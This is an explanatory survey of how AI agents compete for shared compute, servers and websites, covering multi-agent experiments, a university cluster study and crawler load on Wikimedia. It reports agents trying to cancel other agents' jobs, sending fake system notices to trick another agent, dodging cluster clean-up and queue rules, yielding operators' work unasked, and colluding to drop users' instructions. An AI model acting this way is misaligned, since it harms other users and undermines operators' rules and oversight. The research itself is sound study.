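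Advisory leaders succeeded without any power to enforce their decisions, but every user had told their agent to go along with the leader. Leaders also had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares. With a further instruction to rank work strictly by value for the resources it used, teams with a leader beat the coordinator at four and eight users. The coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, so this isn't a fair test of leadership against central control. Technical errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs in most versions with a leader.

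Clear priorities can work without a leader. In the merge-queue environment, four users each want a software fix approved before a release deadline, but the fixes need more time on shared test machines than is available. Opus 5's teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value and Sonnet 5's achieved 78 per cent, while their coordinators achieved 92 and 93 per cent. The teams merged fixes in an order that had little to do with each fix's value. When a leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the leader announced at the start that the last fix would have to wait, both models reached 97 per cent.

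Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order alone. Sonnet 5 also needed an instruction to drop the last fix. These results come from only three scenarios with about five runs each, but they suggest that not having decided whose work should wait was a bigger problem for the teams than unwillingness to wait. In the group-order environment, letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference.

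### Five services on one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a simpler contest for computing power. Five agents provide image, text, video, code and voice services from one server with a capacity of 20 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second). In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 TFLOPS, and the quality of its work rises with the amount it gets. If the requests add up to a total X above 20, the server throttles everyone, and an agent that requested P gets

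P × (20/X)²

Because of the square, overloading the server wastes capacity. Five requests of 4 fill the server exactly, and each agent gets 4. Five requests of 8 add up to 40, so each agent gets only 2 and half of the server's capacity is wasted.

Every agent can still get more by asking for more. If one requests 8 while the others request 4 each, it gets 5.56 and they get 2.78 each. Under the formula, an agent gets more as its request rises, as long as it requests less than the other four combined. The other four always request at least 8 in total, so requesting the maximum of 8 never gives an agent less than a smaller request would. This is a commons dilemma of the same form as the shortcut among eight agents.

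Overload harms all five services in that round, but the next round starts with full capacity. The agents' instructions mention the throttling rule, and reports after each round cover the allocations and the reduction. No agent can penalise another, and throttling is a poor sanction because it cuts every request by the same proportion, including requests from agents that held back.

Huang and colleagues varied only how the instructions ranked two goals. One version put the agent's own quality first and avoiding throttling second, another reversed the order, and a third left them unranked. The second and third versions led to less throttling than the first, but no version eliminated it. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back. The experiment ran each version three times, so it gives little idea of how much the wording matters.

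Huang and colleagues conclude that agents may need better coordination or hard limits as well as instructions. A different allocation rule, which they didn't test, could provide such a limit. If an overloaded server gave each agent at most 4 TFLOPS, an agent that requested 8 would gain nothing at the others' expense.

### Crowding that benefits nobody

Agents can also crowd a resource when each would do better elsewhere. Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 agents one job each and a choice between two servers. In a control version, server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. Agents running on OpenAI's Luna model saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A first. The ten whose jobs were not processed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. All 12 groups followed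 this sequence and took four rounds to finish.

In the main experiment, A had just recovered from a failure, although its status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left, and each saw a record of a successful request at A. When the instructions also explained how A could recover, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in every run. A completed six of the nine jobs, so each agent had a two-thirds chance of success, while B went unused. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed by switching to B.

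In the throttling experiment, the agents' own interests push them towards overload. But here an agent would help both itself and the group by moving to another server. Restraint in the sense of taking less wouldn't help, because an agent that waits misses its deadline. The agents need to choose differently from one another. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without explaining why, spread the requests across the servers and increased the number of completed jobs.

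### Giving up a place in the queue

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines what agents do when nobody mentions sharing, which neither the cluster nor the throttling experiment shows. Two agents share two graphics processors (GPUs), and Slurm, a real job scheduler, decides when each job runs. The first agent has already submitted six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which will fill both GPUs until about a minute before the session ends. The second agent has six jobs of about 3 minutes each, all waiting behind them. Any job unfinished when the session ends is lost.

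The second agent's six jobs need 18 minutes of GPU time in total, the same as one of the first agent's jobs. If the first agent gave up one job in six, the second agent could finish all of its jobs instead of none.

The agents' only instructions are to get their bearings and act as the situation calls for, with nothing about sharing, competing or protecting their own work. They can see the queue and message each other, but nobody gives them a fair share to aim for. The first agent's use harms only the second. The first agent faces no penalty for refusing to yield, there is no later session, and the second agent has nothing useful to offer in return.

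Cassel and colleagues paired five models in every combination and ran each pairing 20 times, for 500 runs. After excluding 46 runs that failed checks for tampering and measurement errors, they found that the first agent gave up 22 per cent of its jobs on average. Grok 4.3 gave up the most, at 34 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 23, Claude Opus 4.8 at 19, Kimi K3 at 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16. Every job that an agent gave up could still have finished in time, so yielding was always a loss.

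Requests seem to have made a large difference to how many jobs the first agent gave up. Four of the models asked for GPU time in 86 to 100 per cent of their runs as the second agent, and the first agent gave up an average of 21 to 28 per cent of its jobs for them. Grok asked in only 23 per cent of runs, and the first agent gave up an average of 10 per cent. Nobody varied the requests independently, so other differences in Grok's behaviour might explain part of the gap. But the first agent could see the other's stalled jobs in the queue even without a message, and seeing them was rarely enough to make it give up its own.

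In a related scenario, giving was more efficient. One agent held 48,000 units of capacity for testing software, enough for six batches of its own. The other had none, but 12,000 units would clear its backlog of 12 smaller batches. Four of the models gave something away in 86 to 98 per cent of sessions, and most agents that gave anything gave exactly 12,000 units. Opus 4.8 gave in only 36 per cent of sessions. It gave in 75 per cent of sessions with another Opus agent and 26 per cent of sessions with the other four models.

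In a third scenario, the researchers swapped the agents' labels. Opus 4.8 gave resources 51 per cent of the time to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus, and 15 per cent of the time to an Opus agent labelled as GPT-5.5. Restraint that depends on an agent's label is weak protection for a resource shared by many companies' agents.

The study's title refers to consideration for another agent's welfare, but Cassel and colleagues say they lack strong evidence that this caused agents to yield. An agent might also yield out of general helpfulness, or because it assumes that both agents' users share a goal.

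Some agents tried to take compute they hadn't been given. Slurm blocked all 153 attempts to cancel or otherwise change the other agent's jobs, but the simulated cluster had nothing to block such attempts. Gemini agents waiting for a GPU also sent ten messages disguised as system notices, telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. The recipients generally recognised the messages as fake.

### Whether restraint fails the user

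On the four-user cluster, holding back is sometimes what the user asked for. Omar told his agent to drop as many checks as it needed to, and Rosa said she could wait until Friday, so their agents serve them well by canceling their jobs to make room for Nadia's. Viktor's agent has a harder choice, because he wants all ten of his runs and the budget may cover only five.

Paliskara and colleagues score the total value of the completed work, with more weight on higher-priority jobs, rather than how well each agent served its own user. A plan can therefore score well even if some users get nothing. Users who don't know in advance whether their own jobs will be urgent would have good reason to accept this rule, given how little the uncoordinated teams achieved. But each run covers a single night, so a user who gives way gets no turn in return. The users' messages are also honest by design. If agents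 ranked real users' jobs by how urgent they sounded, users would have a reason to exaggerate, and candid ones like Rosa would lose out.

The versions with a leader avoid much of the conflict by changing the users' instructions. Once Viktor has told his agent to accept the leader's decision, the agent is obeying him when it gives up five of his runs. The improvement is therefore evidence about agents whose users have all accepted the same authority. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a shared workspace may have no leader.

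Huang and colleagues give their service agents two goals, maintaining their own quality and avoiding throttling, and state which comes first. The agents have no separate users with competing requests, so the conflict is within the instructions. An agent that requests a lot is following its instructions if its own quality comes first, but loyalty can't excuse the same request if avoiding throttling comes first.

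In the GPU experiment, an agent that yields loses work its operator had legitimately scheduled, for the sake of another agent the operator never mentioned. Cassel and colleagues compare this to agents that add unrequested protections for the models they experiment on. In both cases, the agent departs from its task to serve an interest nobody asked it to consider. Cassel and colleagues see risks in such departures, but also in agents that never question harmful instructions. The case for calling the yielding agent disobedient is fairly weak, because the operator asked only for whatever the situation called for. One Opus agent, however, wrote that it had no "obligation to cancel my own legitimate, already-submitted work".

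A Kimi agent refused to yield and told the other agent to take the problem to whoever had set the size of the reservation. That leaves the decision to the people responsible, though an answer might arrive too late. On the cluster, Nadia similarly writes that she would rather hear about a trade-off that night than discover it in the morning. If an agent explains what it proposes to give up, and why, its user can object before the work is lost instead of finding out afterwards that it is missing.

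Agents can also agree among themselves to abandon their users' instructions. A LessWrong post, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, quotes an Anthropic report in which agents had conflicting goals for one codebase. The agents held a tournament to see whose version of the application performed best. The losers conceded the codebase to the winner and gave up what their users had asked for. This ended the conflict peacefully, but the excerpt doesn't mention any user agreeing to the contest.

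An agent that holds back alone can leave its user worse off without saving the resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes this point about agents from different organisations, where those that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to those that don't, and concludes that the controls have to come from rules that cover all the agents. An enforced limit of that kind would mean that users were no longer disadvantaged by having a more considerate agent, but somebody would still have to decide whose jobs come first.

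## Agents and crawlers on real shared infrastructure

The experiments in the previous section used clusters and servers that researchers had set up for them. Agents now also share working machines with people doing research or reading web pages, and some of the operators have published figures.

### Coding agents on a university cluster

For *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity on Harvard University's research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The cluster has about 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs, and 1,611 users submitted 7.1 million jobs in those 26 days. Some users worked through coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which edit files, run commands and submit jobs on a user's behalf.

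An agent works under its user's account, so the account name doesn't show whether a person or an agent issued a command. Zheng and colleagues instead used the computer's records of which program started which. A monitor read these records about five times a second on the login nodes, the shared machines where users prepare their work. The researchers counted a program as agent-driven if the chain led back to a known agent, and as human if it led back to a terminal session with no agent in between. They left out everything else. The method misses programs that start and finish between two readings, and it could count an agent's programs as human if the monitor doesn't recognise the agent.

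| Measure | Share associated with agents | Average per user, compared with other users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 19.5% | |
| Submitted jobs | 55.8% | 5.2 times as many |
| CPU core-hours | 29.1% | 1.7 times as many |
| GPU-hours | 42.7% | 3.1 times as many |

(The last column follows from the shares.)

The paper's abstract attributes these shares to users who run agents, but a later passage attributes them to the agents themselves. If the abstract is right, the shares may include jobs that those users submitted by hand. People who needed the most computing may have been the first to adopt agents, so the table doesn't show that agents made anyone use more. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of users differ.

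### Heavy use and overuse

Agents can use a large share of the GPU-hours without overusing the cluster. Slurm, the cluster's scheduler, starts a job only when the hardware it needs is free, so excess jobs wait in a queue. Running continuously, 2,000 GPUs would supply about 1.25 million GPU-hours in 26 days, and all the jobs together used 724,120, or 58 per cent. For processor cores the figure is 47 per cent. These averages don't show busy hours or shortages of particular GPUs, but an idle GPU-hour can't be saved for later, so an agent that uses one at night may harm no one. Agents were also less wasteful than people in one respect. When a job failed for lack of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request 3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people.

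Overuse is more likely in the services around the GPUs. Agents made 3.18 scheduler queries per submitted job, compared with 1.87 for people, often in loops that repeatedly check whether a job has finished. If those rates apply to all the jobs in the table, agents made about 68 per cent of the queries. They also cancelled 10.3 per cent of their jobs, compared with 2.3 per cent for people, and about a third of their jobs ended within a minute. Such jobs add to the scheduler's work but use little computing time. The cluster's operators had already seen frequent rises in load from this kind of trial and error.

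The shared file system has a similar problem. Its designers expected programs to read large files from start to finish, but agents read small pieces and search for more. Per user, agents searched whole directory trees 7.9 times as often as people did. Each search sends many small requests to the metadata server, which tracks file names, sizes and permissions. According to Zheng and colleagues, one agent searching a large tree can saturate that server and slow down everyone else. The agent's shortcut does a small harm to each of many users.

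Some agents also got around the cluster's rules. They changed the dates on temporary files in bulk so the automatic clean-up wouldn't delete them, ran computations on login nodes, and put production work in the queue meant for quick tests. The study counts what agents did but doesn't measure how long other users waited as a result, so the size of the harm is unknown.

An overloaded scheduler or file system harms everyone who uses the cluster, including the agent's own user. Agents can look at the job queue, but the file system gives them no usable signal to slow down. Slurm's fair-share rule lowers the priority of research groups that have recently done a lot of computing, but it does not penalise queries or file searches. Agent processes had a median age of 7.5 days, so agents could still be running when the damage affects them, but a new session starts without what the agent learned in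 the last one.

### Crawlers on public websites

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages, then follows their links to download more. Most crawlers that collect text and images for AI companies are scripts, not agents that deliberate about what to do. If one shows restraint by pausing between requests, it does so because its operator chose to have it programmed that way.

The best-documented case is the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), written by three of its staff, describes rising demand for its content, especially its 144 million images, videos and other files. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reported that the bandwidth used to download multimedia had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mainly because of AI crawlers.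 Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, according to the Foundation's figures in Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). On average, a bot's page view therefore caused about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

The difference comes from caching. People mostly read popular pages, and the Foundation keeps copies of those in data centres close to its readers. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which have to come from a main data centre. Much of this load is avoidable. Willison (2025) pointed out that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads. A company that uses one crawler for every site avoids having to handle Wikipedia separately, but the Foundation pays for the extra traffic.

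Copying an article doesn't use it up, so the scarce resource is server capacity. Overload slows the site for readers and other crawlers until the requests stop. IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* reports that when former US president Jimmy Carter died, demand for multimedia made pages load slowly for some users. Crawlers can't see one another's requests, and a crawler that has finished copying isn't affected by how the site performs afterwards.

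AI may also harm Wikipedia more slowly, by drawing readers away. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic post on how people use Wikipedia, estimated that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. The Foundation blamed AI answers and social media. Volunteers renew the articles much as breeding renews a fish stock, and the Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, though it presented this as a concern, not a measured effect.

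### Robots.txt and its replacements

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay out of parts of a site by listing those parts in a text file called robots.txt. The file doesn't block access, so a crawler obeys it only if its operator has programmed it to. A crawler that ignores the file can collect more, and its operator faces no penalty unless the site owner finds some other way to respond.

Many site owners took action against crawlers. Meeting slides on crawler traffic from the IETF, which develops internet standards, list articles about trapping misbehaving bots in an "AI Labyrinth" of decoy pages and about blocking entire countries. Some companies sued, which Techdirt considers impractical for open-source projects. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, (p − e)F > g, a trap is a better sanction than a country-wide block because few human readers wander into it. A block shuts out every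 human reader in the country, so e is high.

Disguise lowers p, the chance of catching an offender. Around May 2025 the Foundation noticed unusually high traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil. After improving its detection, it found that much of the traffic in May and June came from bots built to evade detection.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Foundation was blocking or throttling about 25 per cent of automated requests, up to billions a day, for breaking its policies. It also describes new rate limits that allow more requests from bots that identify themselves more reliably, which gives crawler operators an incentive to identify their bots honestly.

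In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it links to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata, its database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, its media library. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) adds that they sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches that database. The Foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The headline of Europa Press' *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026) makes a stronger claim by presenting the outage as part of the agents' activity.

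### Quotas

A quota caps each user's share, so it works even if nobody wants to hold back, but the operator first has to decide who counts as a user. Zheng and colleagues explain why this is hard for file searches. A limit on each process would miss most of the load, because every command an agent runs starts a new process. A limit on each account also fits poorly, since one person may run several agents. Any limit low enough to stop a flood of requests might also slow a legitimate large job.

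Agents may also learn to exploit the rules. If a cluster gave priority to short trial jobs, an agent could split a long computation into five-minute pieces, save its progress after each one and get priority every time. The extra jobs would also increase the scheduler's workload. Zheng and colleagues suggest withdrawing priority from users whose jobs don't look like genuine trials.

### Central scheduling and retry storms

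Programs often resend refused requests, which can turn a brief overload into a lasting one. Suppose a server can do 12 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit and refusing one takes half. Normally 10 requests arrive each second, but in one second 16 arrive. The programs resend every refused request a second later.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Answered | Refused | Answered with a queue | Left waiting in the queue |
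|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 24 (6 more get no reply) | 10 | 0 |

Six extra requests bring the server to a halt because it then spends all its time refusing requests. With a queue that holds requests until there is room, the server clears the same burst in three seconds. If refusals took almost no work, the server would keep answering 12 requests a second, but agents could still run out of attempts.

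Waiting longer before a retry is another form of restraint, because it would help the group but may let agents that retry at once get in first. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) take this decision away from the agents. On 15 April 2026, they ran 11 Claude Code agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three agents failed after connection errors, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented these failures.

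HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many requests run at once, tracks the provider's rate limits, gives each agent a token budget, puts urgent tasks first and retries failed requests itself. After an error, it halves the limit on simultaneous requests, then raises it by 0.5 at a time while responses stay fast. A limit of 10 would drop to 5 and take ten steps to recover.

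Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated provider. With 5 agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. In six harder scenarios with 10 to 50 agents, 73 to 100 per cent failed without it and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. Retries mattered most. In a re-creation of the April incident, 64 per cent of agents failed when HiveMind did everything except retry, and 82 per cent failed when it only limited simultaneous requests.

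These results support central retries, but they are fairly imprecise. The full system lost 18 per cent of its agents in one test of the re-created incident and none in another, so small differences between versions mean little. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would all return at once and trigger the limit again, but they didn't test agents that each wait a random time. In an early test on a real model server, one agent failed because of a dropped connection that HiveMind didn't yet retry. After the researchers fixed this, no agent failed with or without HiveMind, so these tests mainly showed that HiveMind adds very little delay. Every request must also pass through HiveMind, which is easy to arrange for one owner's agents but much harder for those of competing companies.

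### Prices and auctions

Charging for access lets users decide which requests are worth making. The Wikimedia Foundation has sold high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise since 2021, as IBM's article describes. Companies have less reason to pay if they can crawl the site freely, so how well charging works depends on the rate limits and on catching disguised bots.

Charging money for shared resources favours rich users. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, priority slots and other shared resources. The resulting allocation should pass philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

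Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits, and a GPU is free on Monday night and Tuesday night. Ana's agent buys Monday for 60 credits and Ben's buys Tuesday for 20. The outcome passes the test if Monday is worth at least 40 credits more than Tuesday to Ana and at most 40 more to Ben. Ben has 80 credits left for a night when his work is urgent. On the simulated overnight cluster, by contrast, a user who gave way got nothing in return.

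Tomašev and colleagues do not test this proposal experimentally. They concede that more capable agents may bid better, which would bring back the inequality that equal budgets are meant to remove, and that people without agents could not bid at all. An agent also has to know how much its user values a request, and they suggest that high bids might need extra approval.

### Whether restraint survives competition

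The argument that voluntary restraint can't protect a resource shared by several organisations rests on competition. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, repeated interaction favours strategies that extract more, whether or not anyone approves of them, so an organisation whose agents hold back is "quickly out-extracted" by the others.

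Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose ten organisations share a service that can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and it cuts all requests in proportion when demand exceeds that. If nine ask for 100 and the tenth asks for 300, the nine get 83 each and the tenth gets 250. But this drives out restraint only if the extra requests give the tenth organisation an advantage that makes the others copy it or fail. A company that can serve its customers with 83 requests a minute may do neither.

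The document's evidence doesn't settle this. It cites two studies for the point that agents may take more when they see others overusing a resource: GovSim, in which most language models in 2024 depleted the resource, and an older study of learning agents. GovSim's agents didn't belong to competing companies, and those that held back didn't go out of business. The document gives no example of an organisation that lost out by holding back, and it acknowledges that real-world data on agent failures is scarce.

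The internet is a partial counterexample. Since the late 1980s, computers using TCP, its main protocol for sending data reliably, have slowed down when the network is congested, although the network generally doesn't force them to. This restraint lasted largely because it was built into standard software and few users had a reason to change it. HiveMind's rule for halving requests comes from TCP. Agent software could include similar defaults, but an agent that can rewrite its own scripts could remove them.

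Ostrom's successful groups limited their own use through monitoring and penalties, so her findings don't contradict the Gradient Institute, which cites her work. Her conditions fit the Harvard cluster better than the open web. The cluster has named accounts and a mild penalty for heavy computing, which falls on a whole research group and so gives colleagues some reason to watch one another's agents. On the web, anyone can send requests, disguised crawlers escape monitoring, and a crawler's operator has no vote on a site's policy.

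One of the Gradient Institute's proposed controls fits badly with her findings. It would automatically slow or stop access when total use passed a threshold, and keep the threshold secret so that agents couldn't exploit it. But an agent that doesn't know the limit can't deliberately stay within it, and users can't help improve a rule they can't see.
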